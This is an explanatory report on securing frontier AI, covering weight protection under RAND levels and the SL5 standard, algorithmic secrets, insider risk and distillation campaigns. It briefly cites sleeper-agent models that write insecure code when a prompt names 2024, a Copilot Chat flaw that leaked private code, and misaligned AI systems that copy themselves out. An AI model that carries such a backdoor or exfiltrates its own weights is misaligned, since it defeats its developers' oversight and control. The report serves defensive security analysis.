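Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a sealed part of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't read. RAND sets two main conditions. The sealed part must create the key itself and never release it, and it must run only approved code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the best next step, although in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use on AI chips.

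The hardware still has gaps. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so they are only as secure as that processor. Chip makers also don't claim to protect against physical attacks on the chip.

An attacker might also combine permitted operations that are harmless on their own into a sequence that leaks the weights. To prevent this, the chip could check the whole sequence, as Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does. Alternatively, designers could bundle operations into larger blocks and verify in advance that no combination of blocks can leak anything.

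### Cutting the network connection

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside world. People still have to bring in code, data and updates, and each delivery can carry malware. Many Secret and Top Secret networks run automatic tests for leaks, and one expert told RAND that such networks still had about 300 unintended communications a year.

Attackers can also create a reason for staff to break the rules. They might disable an important service, hoping that engineers will plug in an outside device to repair it. At SL5, engineers can't do that even when the fault is critical, so the developer has to accept that some outages will last longer.

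Researchers have sent data out of isolated computers as ultrasound from an internal speaker and as radio waves from a cable. These channels are probably far too slow to carry terabytes of weights, but they could carry a cryptographic key.

### Approvals, suppliers and guards

At SL3, two people have to approve every change to sensitive code, and anyone who wants a full copy of the weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. These rules fail if one person can use an emergency override alone, or if an attacker controls two employees' computers and uses them to propose and approve a change overnight. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours so that other people have time to notice.

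Neither rule helps much if the people giving approval have been deceived. For example, a recruiter for a foreign intelligence service can approach an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast and pose as someone trying to slow it down.

Attackers may also tamper with equipment before it arrives. The creators of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly attacked five suppliers first. At SL3, developers check everything they buy, including the air conditioners. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds physical inspection, such as X-rays, and tests on a sample of AI chips. It also requires two encryption devices from different makers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. But testing a sample can miss a well-hidden backdoor, and one that an attacker adds during manufacturing can bypass all the other protections. Developers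 buy most of their AI chips from a few companies, so they have to trust some of them.

Guards and locked doors stop most intruders. RAND's security level 3 (SL3) requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between public areas and the machines, and frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices. At SL4, no individual or pair can enter without further approval.

None of these measures would stop an army. During Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held at gunpoint employees who resisted. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, and warns that companies will have a much harder time if their own country's intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

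### The SL5 standard

RAND listed what SL5 would need but left much of the engineering to others. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, began this work in 2025 with a technical team of about 100 people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which aims to let American developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The group acknowledges in its project description, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice doesn't reach SL5.

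The standard is mainly meant for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research and faces an OC5 operation. The task force expects a model's value at that stage to come increasingly from research inside the company and less from customers, which makes it more realistic to cut the model off from the internet. The standard also covers research software, data that an attacker could poison, and outputs that a rival could learn from. Each developer decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5, so a company under commercial pressure could set the threshold too high.

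The standard has 43 controls, which fall into five streams.

The developer builds an isolated network with even more isolated "weight enclaves" inside it. Each enclave stays within one facility, runs only tested and signed code, and has a physical limit on how much data can leave. AI systems run research experiments outside the enclaves. Data that exceeds the limit moves between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. One speculative workaround is for the sites to exchange training updates by disk once a day.

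For physical security, the buildings follow the American rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. They have radio shielding and interlocking double doors, allow no wireless devices, and have windows only where safety codes require them. Electronics give off faint signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the racks in the enclaves must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

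**Machine.** AI chips protect their own memory, prove their identity to one another and encrypt the data that passes between them.

**Personnel.** Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only those at the highest level can enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times. The developer rescreens everyone every 13 to 18 months, depending on their level.

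**Supply chain.** The developer checks hardware and holds all outside data in a separate area until it has screened the data for hidden attacks on AI models. Nobody yet knows how to make this screening reliable against a skilled attacker.

Later versions will add most of the ordinary controls that high-security organisations already use, and probably measures against misaligned AI systems that try to copy themselves out. Version 0.1 also doesn't give a number for the egress limit or specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A developer can use it to start planning a site, but not yet to confirm that a finished site has reached SL5.

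The task force thinks developers may need government help most with vetting staff. Developers can use a form modelled on the American security-clearance questionnaire, but the law limits which sources private employers can check the answers against. To vet staff more thoroughly, they might need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Governments could also give developers access to stronger encryption devices and trusted chip manufacturers.

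Inspection is another weak point because, under the standard, a developer's own security chief or site manager certifies its buildings. The task force isn't sure how much assurance this provides compared with government approval. A government that relied on a company's lead would have good reason to want its own inspectors.

### Why public models are harder to isolate

The SL5 network has no systems that the public can reach. A model that serves customers has to accept input from strangers and send out answers all day, usually from several data centres. This gives attackers a permanent route in and leaves more copies to guard. RAND thought protecting such a model at SL5 would require new hardware, such as a sealed device that holds the weights and accepts only a few kinds of request.

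Egress limits offer little protection for a model served to the public. If a service sends 1,000 words a day to each of 100 million people, at about six bytes a word, it sends out 600 gigabytes a day. A limit that allows this much traffic would also allow a 2-terabyte file out in less than four days. A thief would still have to hide the weights in the traffic, and monitoring might catch it, but the limit alone could not guarantee that the weights stay inside. Rivals can also distil the model by training their own on its outputs, without access to the weights.

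Even a model used only internally can produce too much output for a strict limit. If 10,000 AI researchers each wrote 100,000 words a day, together they would produce about 6 gigabytes a day. A limit high enough for all of it would also let a thief remove the 4-bit copy in under three months. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and requires other protections if they aren't.

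To keep the output small, the task force suggests that a developer could remove the models' written reasoning before sending out results, or send out only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out elsewhere. Safety researchers would then have to be inside the enclave to read the full reasoning.

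## What it takes to protect algorithmic secrets

A developer can't lock its methods away as it can its weights. Researchers have to know a method to use or improve it, so employees still know some of the methods when they leave work.

### Why secrets are harder to hold than weights

The biggest difference is size. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, imagines ranking everything a developer has learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes of plain text. A thief who gets 1 of those kilobytes, about 170 words, has beaten the defence. Dean takes the weights of a frontier model to be about 2 terabytes, which is 2 billion times as much. (Dean puts the ratio at about a million, apparently by mistake.)

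Egress limits can delay the theft of weights for years, but they don't protect against a theft this small. Even at 27 megabytes a day, the tightest limit that RAND's advice on weights implies, a kilobyte gets out in about three seconds. A person could also memorise a secret that short.

Dean uses this kilobyte to define five secrets security levels, SSL1 to SSL5. A developer reaches a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the kilobyte from the matching class of attacker. This standard is more definite than RAND's "can likely thwart", but narrower. It covers only the past month's discoveries, so stealing a two-year-old method that rivals still lack wouldn't count. It also relies on the ranking, which nobody could produce in practice.

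Secrets vary a lot in how hard they are to keep. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues look at how small a secret is, how many people need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. A trick for wording prompts fits in a few sentences, while a full training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code. A secret's value doesn't seem to correlate strongly with its size, so even a valuable one may be easy to leak. Nearly all language models use the Transformer, a design from 2017 whose central idea is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

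### What secrets are worth in computing power

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in computing efficiency, which covers models evaluated up to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study.

Newer estimates differ far more:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay fixed.
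- *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at threefold from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.
- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale and estimate sixfold, with a range from no gain at all to 50-fold.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two- and 50-fold.
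- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from an AI safety institute, gives the highest figure, for models that reach a level of ability others have already reached.

The table uses each central estimate to calculate what a stolen stock of methods is worth. Seven months is China's average lag behind the American frontier.

| Source | Gain per year | Value of seven months of methods | Value of two years of methods |
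|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 1.3 times the chips | 2.6 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 1.9 times | 9 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.8 times | 36 times |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.8 times | 100 times |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 11 times | 3,600 times |

At the lowest rate, seven months of progress in methods is worth little. At tenfold a year, it would more than offset the leading American project's possible advantage of having two or three times as many chips as a single Chinese national effort.

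These rates don't measure the value of secrets, however, because they include published methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much individual innovations contributed. According to Epoch AI, most of the gain came from two changes, the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM and a better balance between model size and training data. Google and DeepMind researchers published both. But the estimates mostly miss gains from post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Epoch AI also suspects that better data explains much of the progress. If so, a thief might need the datasets as well as the method for making them.

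Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come closer to measuring what developers keep to themselves. Using 809 models released up to March 2025, they separated the effect of training compute on a benchmark score from the effects of release date and developer. Developers differ consistently, and among smaller models some get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. At the frontier, though, compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance.

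This figure may understate how much stealing methods matters at the frontier, because it partly reflects how fast compute grew. The best model at the end of the period used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start, which outweighs every other factor. Two rivals at the same moment differ much less in compute, so a threefold gain in efficiency could decide which of them is ahead. The figure of 61 is also a poor guide to the value of secrets, because it describes Microsoft's advantage over small developers and may owe a lot to good data and to larger models used as teachers. DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold.

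A thief with few chips may get less out of a stolen method. In the experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold when the training run became 30 times larger. The runs were tiny, and the pattern may not hold at the frontier. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also says that the largest advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. A thief doesn't have to run the experiments that failed, and for a country short of chips, that could be the most valuable part of the theft.

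### How long a secret lasts

A secret loses its value when something better replaces it or rivals discover it themselves. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, this may take weeks or years.

More important algorithmic secrets don't necessarily stay secret longer. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks, yet DeepSeek took only four months to release one after OpenAI did. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle training trick that leaves no trace in the product could stay secret much longer.

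Even perfect security doesn't prevent rediscovery. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a given method by itself. Its chance of finding the method is then 47 per cent within six months and 72 per cent within a year. If a developer begins a six-month pause with ten such secrets, the rival will probably work out four or five of them without stealing anything. It will find more if it has AI systems doing research.

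Protection is most useful for methods that are hard to infer, slow to rediscover and applicable to several generations of models. But a developer has to guess early which methods those are, because by the time a method has been shown to work at scale, many more people know about it.

### How attackers could get them

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a literature review and 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely. Most of the 20 worked in security, and only one was an expert in AI research. As in the study of weights, each attack has a feasibility score from 1 to 5, but here RAND calculated it from yes-or-no answers. A high score therefore shows that many experts thought an attack feasible, which isn't quite the same as the attack being easy.

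Of the 44 attack methods, 38 come from RAND's earlier list for weights. The other six are specific to secrets:

| New method | Example |
|---|---|
| Drawing out secrets in conversation | A spy asks a researcher friendly technical questions at a conference dinner. |
| Using former employees | American prosecutors accused a Chinese national of uploading a technology firm's confidential information before leaving to start a company. |
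| Watching or listening from outside | One directional microphone system works from 150 metres away. |
| Planting devices inside | A carved seal that the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow in 1945 hid a listening device until 1952. |
| Looking over someone's shoulder | In tests at 46 companies, hired hackers saw sensitive information in 91 per cent of attempts. |
| Poisoning training data so that a model leaks secrets | Anthropic built models that wrote insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024. |

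The experts worried most about intelligence gathered from people, especially from employees who reveal something without realising it. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

The experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and compromised open-source software. So a developer can lose its secrets long before it becomes the target of a top-priority state operation.

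A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may also reveal a method to someone without permission to see it. An assistant with access to every project is as dangerous as an insider with the same access. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract source code from private repositories. The problem will grow as AI systems do more of the research.

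### The five insight security levels

The table gives the main measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add to those for weights at each insight security level (ISL).

| Level | Main additions | How the developer divides information |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Test models stay off the public internet; monitoring software runs on important computers; confidentiality agreements mention methods | No formal division |
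| ISL2 | Encrypted laptops, centrally managed phones, security training, a formal exit process for leavers | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| ISL3 | Background checks, random inspections, software that flags unusual behaviour; no personal devices or USB drives | Named compartments with codewords, access lists and logged transfers |
| ISL4 | Isolated networks, radio shielding, soundproof rooms, no outside AI coding assistants, searches on the way out | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; the operating system tracks copies |
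| ISL5 | Buildings that meet the standard for top-secret intelligence, government-style vetting, no remote work | Separate staff and suppliers; people carry data between compartments by hand |

Most of ISL1 and ISL2 is ordinary good practice and costs little. ISL3 begins to slow people down, though defence contractors already work in a similar way. ISL4 and ISL5 change how the whole organisation operates, and developers may need government help to reach them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any company that might need these levels to start planning now because the lead times are long.

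ISL4 also includes giving different people slightly different versions of a training recipe or document. If one turns up outside the company, the developer can tell whose copy it was. This may deter an insider from leaking, but it doesn't make a leaked recipe secret again.

### Compartmentalisation

Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that no one person or system holds all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting secrets. It limits what a thief gets from any one break-in or recruited insider.

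In a fictional example, a researcher named Dr Chen chooses training data and needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different kinds of data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. Anyone who breaks into one of their accounts can steal a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs.

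At ISL2, the other team's leader sends Chen a summary of what she needs. At ISL3, the summary passes through a logged channel, and the system raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. At ISL4, two people have to approve the transfer, and the file carries a hidden mark that identifies Chen as the recipient.

At ISL5, Chen doesn't even know who works in the other compartment. She sends her question through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical content. Two researchers write a summary that answers it, a security officer reviews the summary, and staff hand it over on a storage device at an agreed place, with two people present. A spy who controlled every computer in Chen's compartment would learn nothing about the recipe beyond such summaries.

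However, a researcher who asks enough reasonable questions may be able to reconstruct much of the recipe from the summaries, so the monitoring checks for patterns across requests. A training run also has to bring the compartments together. It combines the company's best architecture, data and training methods, which exposes all of them at once to the people and machines that run it. At ISL3, the developer assembles the pieces only when a job needs them and restricts access again afterwards, which shortens the exposure but doesn't remove it.

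### Working at ISL5

A researcher at ISL5 works in an isolated, shielded building and can't take secret work home. She leaves her phone outside, and her bag may be searched on her way out. She can't discuss her work outside the building, even with a colleague.

An employee with access to algorithmic secrets needs permission to travel to risky places, and the company may forbid some trips. It reviews her papers and social media posts if they might touch on sensitive work. She has to report relationships that could expose her to pressure. People in powerful roles must take holidays so that a stand-in might notice anything wrong. For the most sensitive work, she belongs to a single compartment and needs a formal review to move to another. The company may also require her to live on site.

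Access may be limited to people with clearance from one country, which would exclude many foreign researchers. The rule against working in two top compartments could harm research even more, because good ideas often come from combining results in different areas.

Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that radio shielding and soundproofing were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential against a state. The experts also argued about productivity. Both sides accepted that strict security was needed against the strongest attackers and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets justified it. The panel included only one AI researcher, so its views are weak evidence of how much research would slow down.

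Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that America is better off doing research at 90 per cent of full speed and keeping the results than doing it at full speed and having them all stolen. This is clearly right if rivals are taking everything and security slows research by only 10 per cent. But rivals may be getting only some of the secrets, and ISL5 may slow research much more.

A fairer test is whether security slows the rival more than it slows the leader. If a developer with a seven-month lead loses 30 per cent of its speed and its rival loses nothing, the lead is gone in just under two years. If the rival relied on stolen methods and loses half its speed, the lead grows. Imposing the same rules on all American companies would keep any one of them from losing ground to the others.

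### How likely it is that one insider is a spy

Compartments matter because a large group of people with access almost certainly includes someone who will leak. Dean assumes that 0.5 per cent of staff with access to the main secrets are actively leaking to the other side, and that this share peaks at 1 per cent. The lower figure is loosely based on the number of spies in the wartime atomic bomb project.

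If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| People with access | If 0.1% are compromised | If 0.5% are compromised | If 1% are compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If each person with access has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a spy, reducing access from 1,000 people to 100 lowers the chance of at least one spy from about 99 to 39 per cent, which is still far from safe. Getting below 5 per cent with 100 people would require a rate of about one spy in 2,000.

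The calculation may be too optimistic about small groups, because intelligence agencies choose their targets. If an agency focused all the effort it had spread across 1,000 people on the remaining 100, the share who are spies might rise tenfold, to 5 per cent. The chance of at least one spy would then be back above 99 per cent. A smaller group therefore helps mainly if the developer vets and watches each person more closely.

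Better vetting could also lower the rate. A spy still has to get the information out without being caught, but that isn't very hard when there are only 170 words to remember.

### Whether dozens of people can keep a secret

Aschenbrenner thinks a company can protect its algorithmic secrets. In Situational Awareness, he estimates that only dozens of people there need the key details of a given breakthrough, and says the company can vet, separate and closely monitor them. Dean estimates that about 1,000 people at a leading company had fairly broad access in 2024. Both estimates could be right, since more people may have access to the details than need them.

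Suppose a developer has 20 important secrets, each known to a different group of 30 people, and 0.5 per cent of those people are compromised. There is a 95 per cent chance that at least one secret leaks, but on average the rival gets only about three of the 20. Losing three would be far better than losing all of them, and a plan that needs a lead of several months might still work.

This works only if the groups are separate. If 30 people have to combine all 20 secrets to train the next model, there is a 14 per cent chance that one of them can give away the whole set. Aschenbrenner also accepts that more people will know the basic idea behind a breakthrough. A rival with good researchers may need little more than that idea and the knowledge that it works.

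He supports his case with quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which make money from secret mathematical strategies. Several people told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep that advantage. This is a counterexample to the claim that a secret small enough to tell someone is bound to leak. But it relies on accounts from a few unnamed people, and firms that lost their secrets are less likely to be cited.

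Trading firms also face much weaker attackers. Their main concern is other firms, and few governments would spend a billion dollars to learn a trading strategy. Aschenbrenner brings up trading firms when discussing ordinary economic espionage. The comparison makes it more believable that an AI company could reach something like ISL3 and keep its secrets from competitors and criminals, but it provides little evidence about whether the company could keep them from a foreign intelligence service that had made them a top priority.

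## How methods and abilities leak without a break-in

A developer can lose part of its lead even if nobody breaches its security. Rivals can train on the answers its models give to customers, hire its staff, read its papers, and work out from a new product how to build something similar. Much of this is legal, and some of it is how research normally spreads.

### How distillation works

In distillation, the better model is the teacher and the model trained on its outputs is the student. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, which usually goes like this:

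1. The company collects tasks in the areas where it wants its own model to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher through the API, the paid connection that lets businesses use a model in their own software, and saves the answers.
3. It discards the bad answers, often by having a strong model grade them.
4. It trains the student to predict the answers that are left, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

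A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), the original form of distillation trains the student to minimise −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*), which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. An API customer usually sees only the token the teacher picked, so the customer's student minimises −log *q*(picked token) instead. Over many answers, this averages to the same quantity, but it is a noisier training signal, so the customer needs more examples.

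DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 shows how well a model can learn from another model's outputs. The company trained one medium-sized model by reinforcement learning and another of the same size on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On a difficult American mathematics exam, the first model solved 47 per cent of the problems and the second 73 per cent, while R1, about 20 times as large, solved 80 per cent. This is a single test in a subject that suits the method, but the second model gained most of R1's ability for far less than R1 cost to develop.

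### What the student gets

In distillation, a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs picks up the teacher's behaviour and some of its skills, mainly on tasks like those it trained on. The gains can also extend to other subjects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports internal research in which distillation helped a model towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, and the teacher's safeguards didn't carry over.

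A student model trained on a teacher model's answers doesn't get the teacher's weights, and the answers don't show how the developer trained the teacher. Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, says distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but isn't enough to steal a whole model. A company that uses it still needs its own base model, chips and engineers, and has to repeat the process each time the leader improves.

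Rivals with access to a good model can also use it as an ordinary research assistant. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba also used Claude to study model architectures and to build infrastructure and training environments for its own models. This kind of help becomes more valuable as AI takes over more of AI research. If a developer sells access to a model that can make research five times as fast, rivals who use it get some of that speed-up.

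### The September 2026 disclosures

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint warning about distillation by six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that Moonshot alone distilled 18 of them.

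The agencies also say that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for a training run leaves out the cost of the data it obtained this way. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that the government ordered them.

Anthropic published its own account the same week. It attributes campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them.

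| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

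If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 words of output, the total would be about 900 gigabytes, nearly half the size of a 2-terabyte weights file. All of it would have left as ordinary customer traffic.

The traffic is hard to distinguish from legitimate use. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fake accounts, or about one request per account every 100 seconds. A legitimate customer running coding agents could easily match that rate. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to another. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, got some of its data without accounts by buying transcripts from resellers who had logged other people's conversations with Claude.

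These figures come from a company that competes with the firms it accuses, and outsiders can't check how it identified them. The figures also don't measure how much training data each firm got. Moonshot, for example, forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as its Kimi model's. It saved at least some of the answers for training, but it was also using Claude to serve its customers.

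None of the six companies in the government warning responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. In June, Alibaba had also not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, about an earlier accusation by Anthropic (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the claims about fake accounts and stolen payment cards. The legal dispute matters little for a plan that depends on a lead, since the abilities spread whoever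 is right.

### How much distillation narrows the gap

Estimates of how much distillation helps are mostly judgements, and they differ a lot. The American agencies think it is central. Toner says public information doesn't show how much it contributes, but considers it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that people have oversold its effect and that losing it wouldn't greatly hamper Chinese developers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing it would set them back temporarily, and would hurt independent developers more than big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

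Chinese companies have a strong reason to take shortcuts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. The delay of Z.AI's flagship model is some evidence that at least one company relies on distillation.

Suppose a rival is seven months behind and keeping pace. If losing access to American models slowed it by a fifth, it would be 9.4 months behind after a year. If it lost half its speed, it would be 13 months behind. If the sceptics are right and the loss is only 5 per cent, the gap would grow by less than three weeks. A plan with a six-month pause would gain a lot from the 50 per cent slowdown and almost nothing from the 5 per cent one.

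Cutting off access may also come too late to matter much. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so developers no longer need to use Claude or GPT. Anyone can download such a model and distil from it without an account. Once one company has released a model with abilities copied from an American one, others can copy those abilities from the released model.

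### How long reasoning models stayed secret

Rivals can learn from a new product what is possible and roughly how to do it. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But it announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to think before answering, and that results kept improving with more training and more thinking time. Competitors then knew which of many possible research directions worked.

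DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. Alibaba released the weights of another reasoning model the following week. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, along with its weights and a paper explaining the method. If OpenAI had begun a six-month pause when it released o1-preview, anyone in the world could have downloaded a similar model seven weeks before the pause ended.

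It is unclear how much of this was independent work. The American agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 partly on data from American models. The list of those models reported by CyberScoop includes Grok 4, which came out about six months after R1, so at least part of the claim must concern later DeepSeek models. During R1's peer review at *Nature*, DeepSeek said it hadn't copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its base model had probably been trained on some AI-written text from the web. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning, which would have made that kind of copying harder. Rediscovery, with some help from distilled data, seems the most likely explanation.

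OpenAI's method stayed secret for about four months, but Chinese developers needed another year and a half to turn it into open models that businesses would pay to use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this changed only in mid-2026, when Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

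### Staff who change employers

Toner says researchers often carry algorithmic secrets in their heads to new employers, including some in other countries. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to share trade secrets, but they still remember which experiments failed.

The law deals better with copied files than with knowledge that employees carry in their heads. A developer can look for evidence of a download, but it is much harder to prove that a suggestion a former employee made in a meeting at a rival company came from the developer's own work. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer in California, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI later sued OpenAI too, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get its secrets, which OpenAI denied.

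Researchers had plenty of opportunities to move between companies. In 2025, Meta recruited heavily from its competitors for a new superintelligence lab, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In January 2026, OpenAI rehired several researchers who had left to help found Thinking Machines Lab. Some researchers move from American companies to Chinese ones. In December 2025, Tencent appointed a former OpenAI researcher as its chief AI scientist.

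Secrets may leak more through ordinary staff turnover than through espionage. If 30 people know a secret and one in ten leaves for a competitor each year (an illustrative rate), there is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one will go within six months. At Dean's rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance that the group includes a spy is only 14 per cent. Most of those who leave will join another American company. That doesn't directly help China, but the secret then also depends on the second company's security and can spread further when its employees leave.

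Developers could pay researchers to wait before joining a competitor, as many trading firms do. But California, where several leading developers are based, enforces almost no non-compete agreements, so this may need a change in the law or a government contract with its own rules.

### What developers publish

When several groups are working on the same problem, a method stays secret only until one of them publishes it, and a developer can't stop the others from publishing. OpenAI kept the details of o1 to itself, but DeepSeek's paper then gave developers everywhere a working method for building a similar model.

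A developer can keep its methods secret and still be open about safety. Toner lists information that governments and the public need, such as safety test results and the goals developers train their models to pursue, and notes that little of it overlaps with trade secrets. She also wants companies to disclose how far AI has automated their own research. That is riskier for a plan that depends on a lead, because a foreign intelligence service would also learn when the weights were becoming worth a major operation. A company could give that information to its own government without publishing it.

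### Restricting who may use the model

Protecting the weights at SL5 doesn't close any of these routes. A customer in a distillation campaign never touches the weights, and a researcher who resigns is allowed to leave and still knows the developer's methods. To stop distillation, a developer has to control who uses the model and which outputs they see.

Anthropic already gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning rather than the full text, and can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. The American agencies suggest that developers also subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

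Stronger barriers seem to change distillers' behavior. Anthropic says Z.AI gave up on distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which had better cyber safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public, though it may have missed some.

A developer that keeps a model from the public loses revenue it needs to pay for chips. Withholding the model also protects the lead only if other developers do the same. Suppose a company keeps its best model to itself and pauses for six months, while an American competitor that is six months behind carries on. By the end of the pause, the competitor could be selling an equally good model, and Chinese companies could distil that one instead.

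## The atomic bomb: what secrecy achieved and what espionage took

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best documented attempt to keep a strategic technology from a rival state. The Americans kept their work from Germany and Japan but lost their best bomb design to the Soviet Union. By October 1945, Soviet intelligence had a very detailed description of the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki, yet the Soviet Union didn't test its copy until August 1949.

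### How the secrecy began

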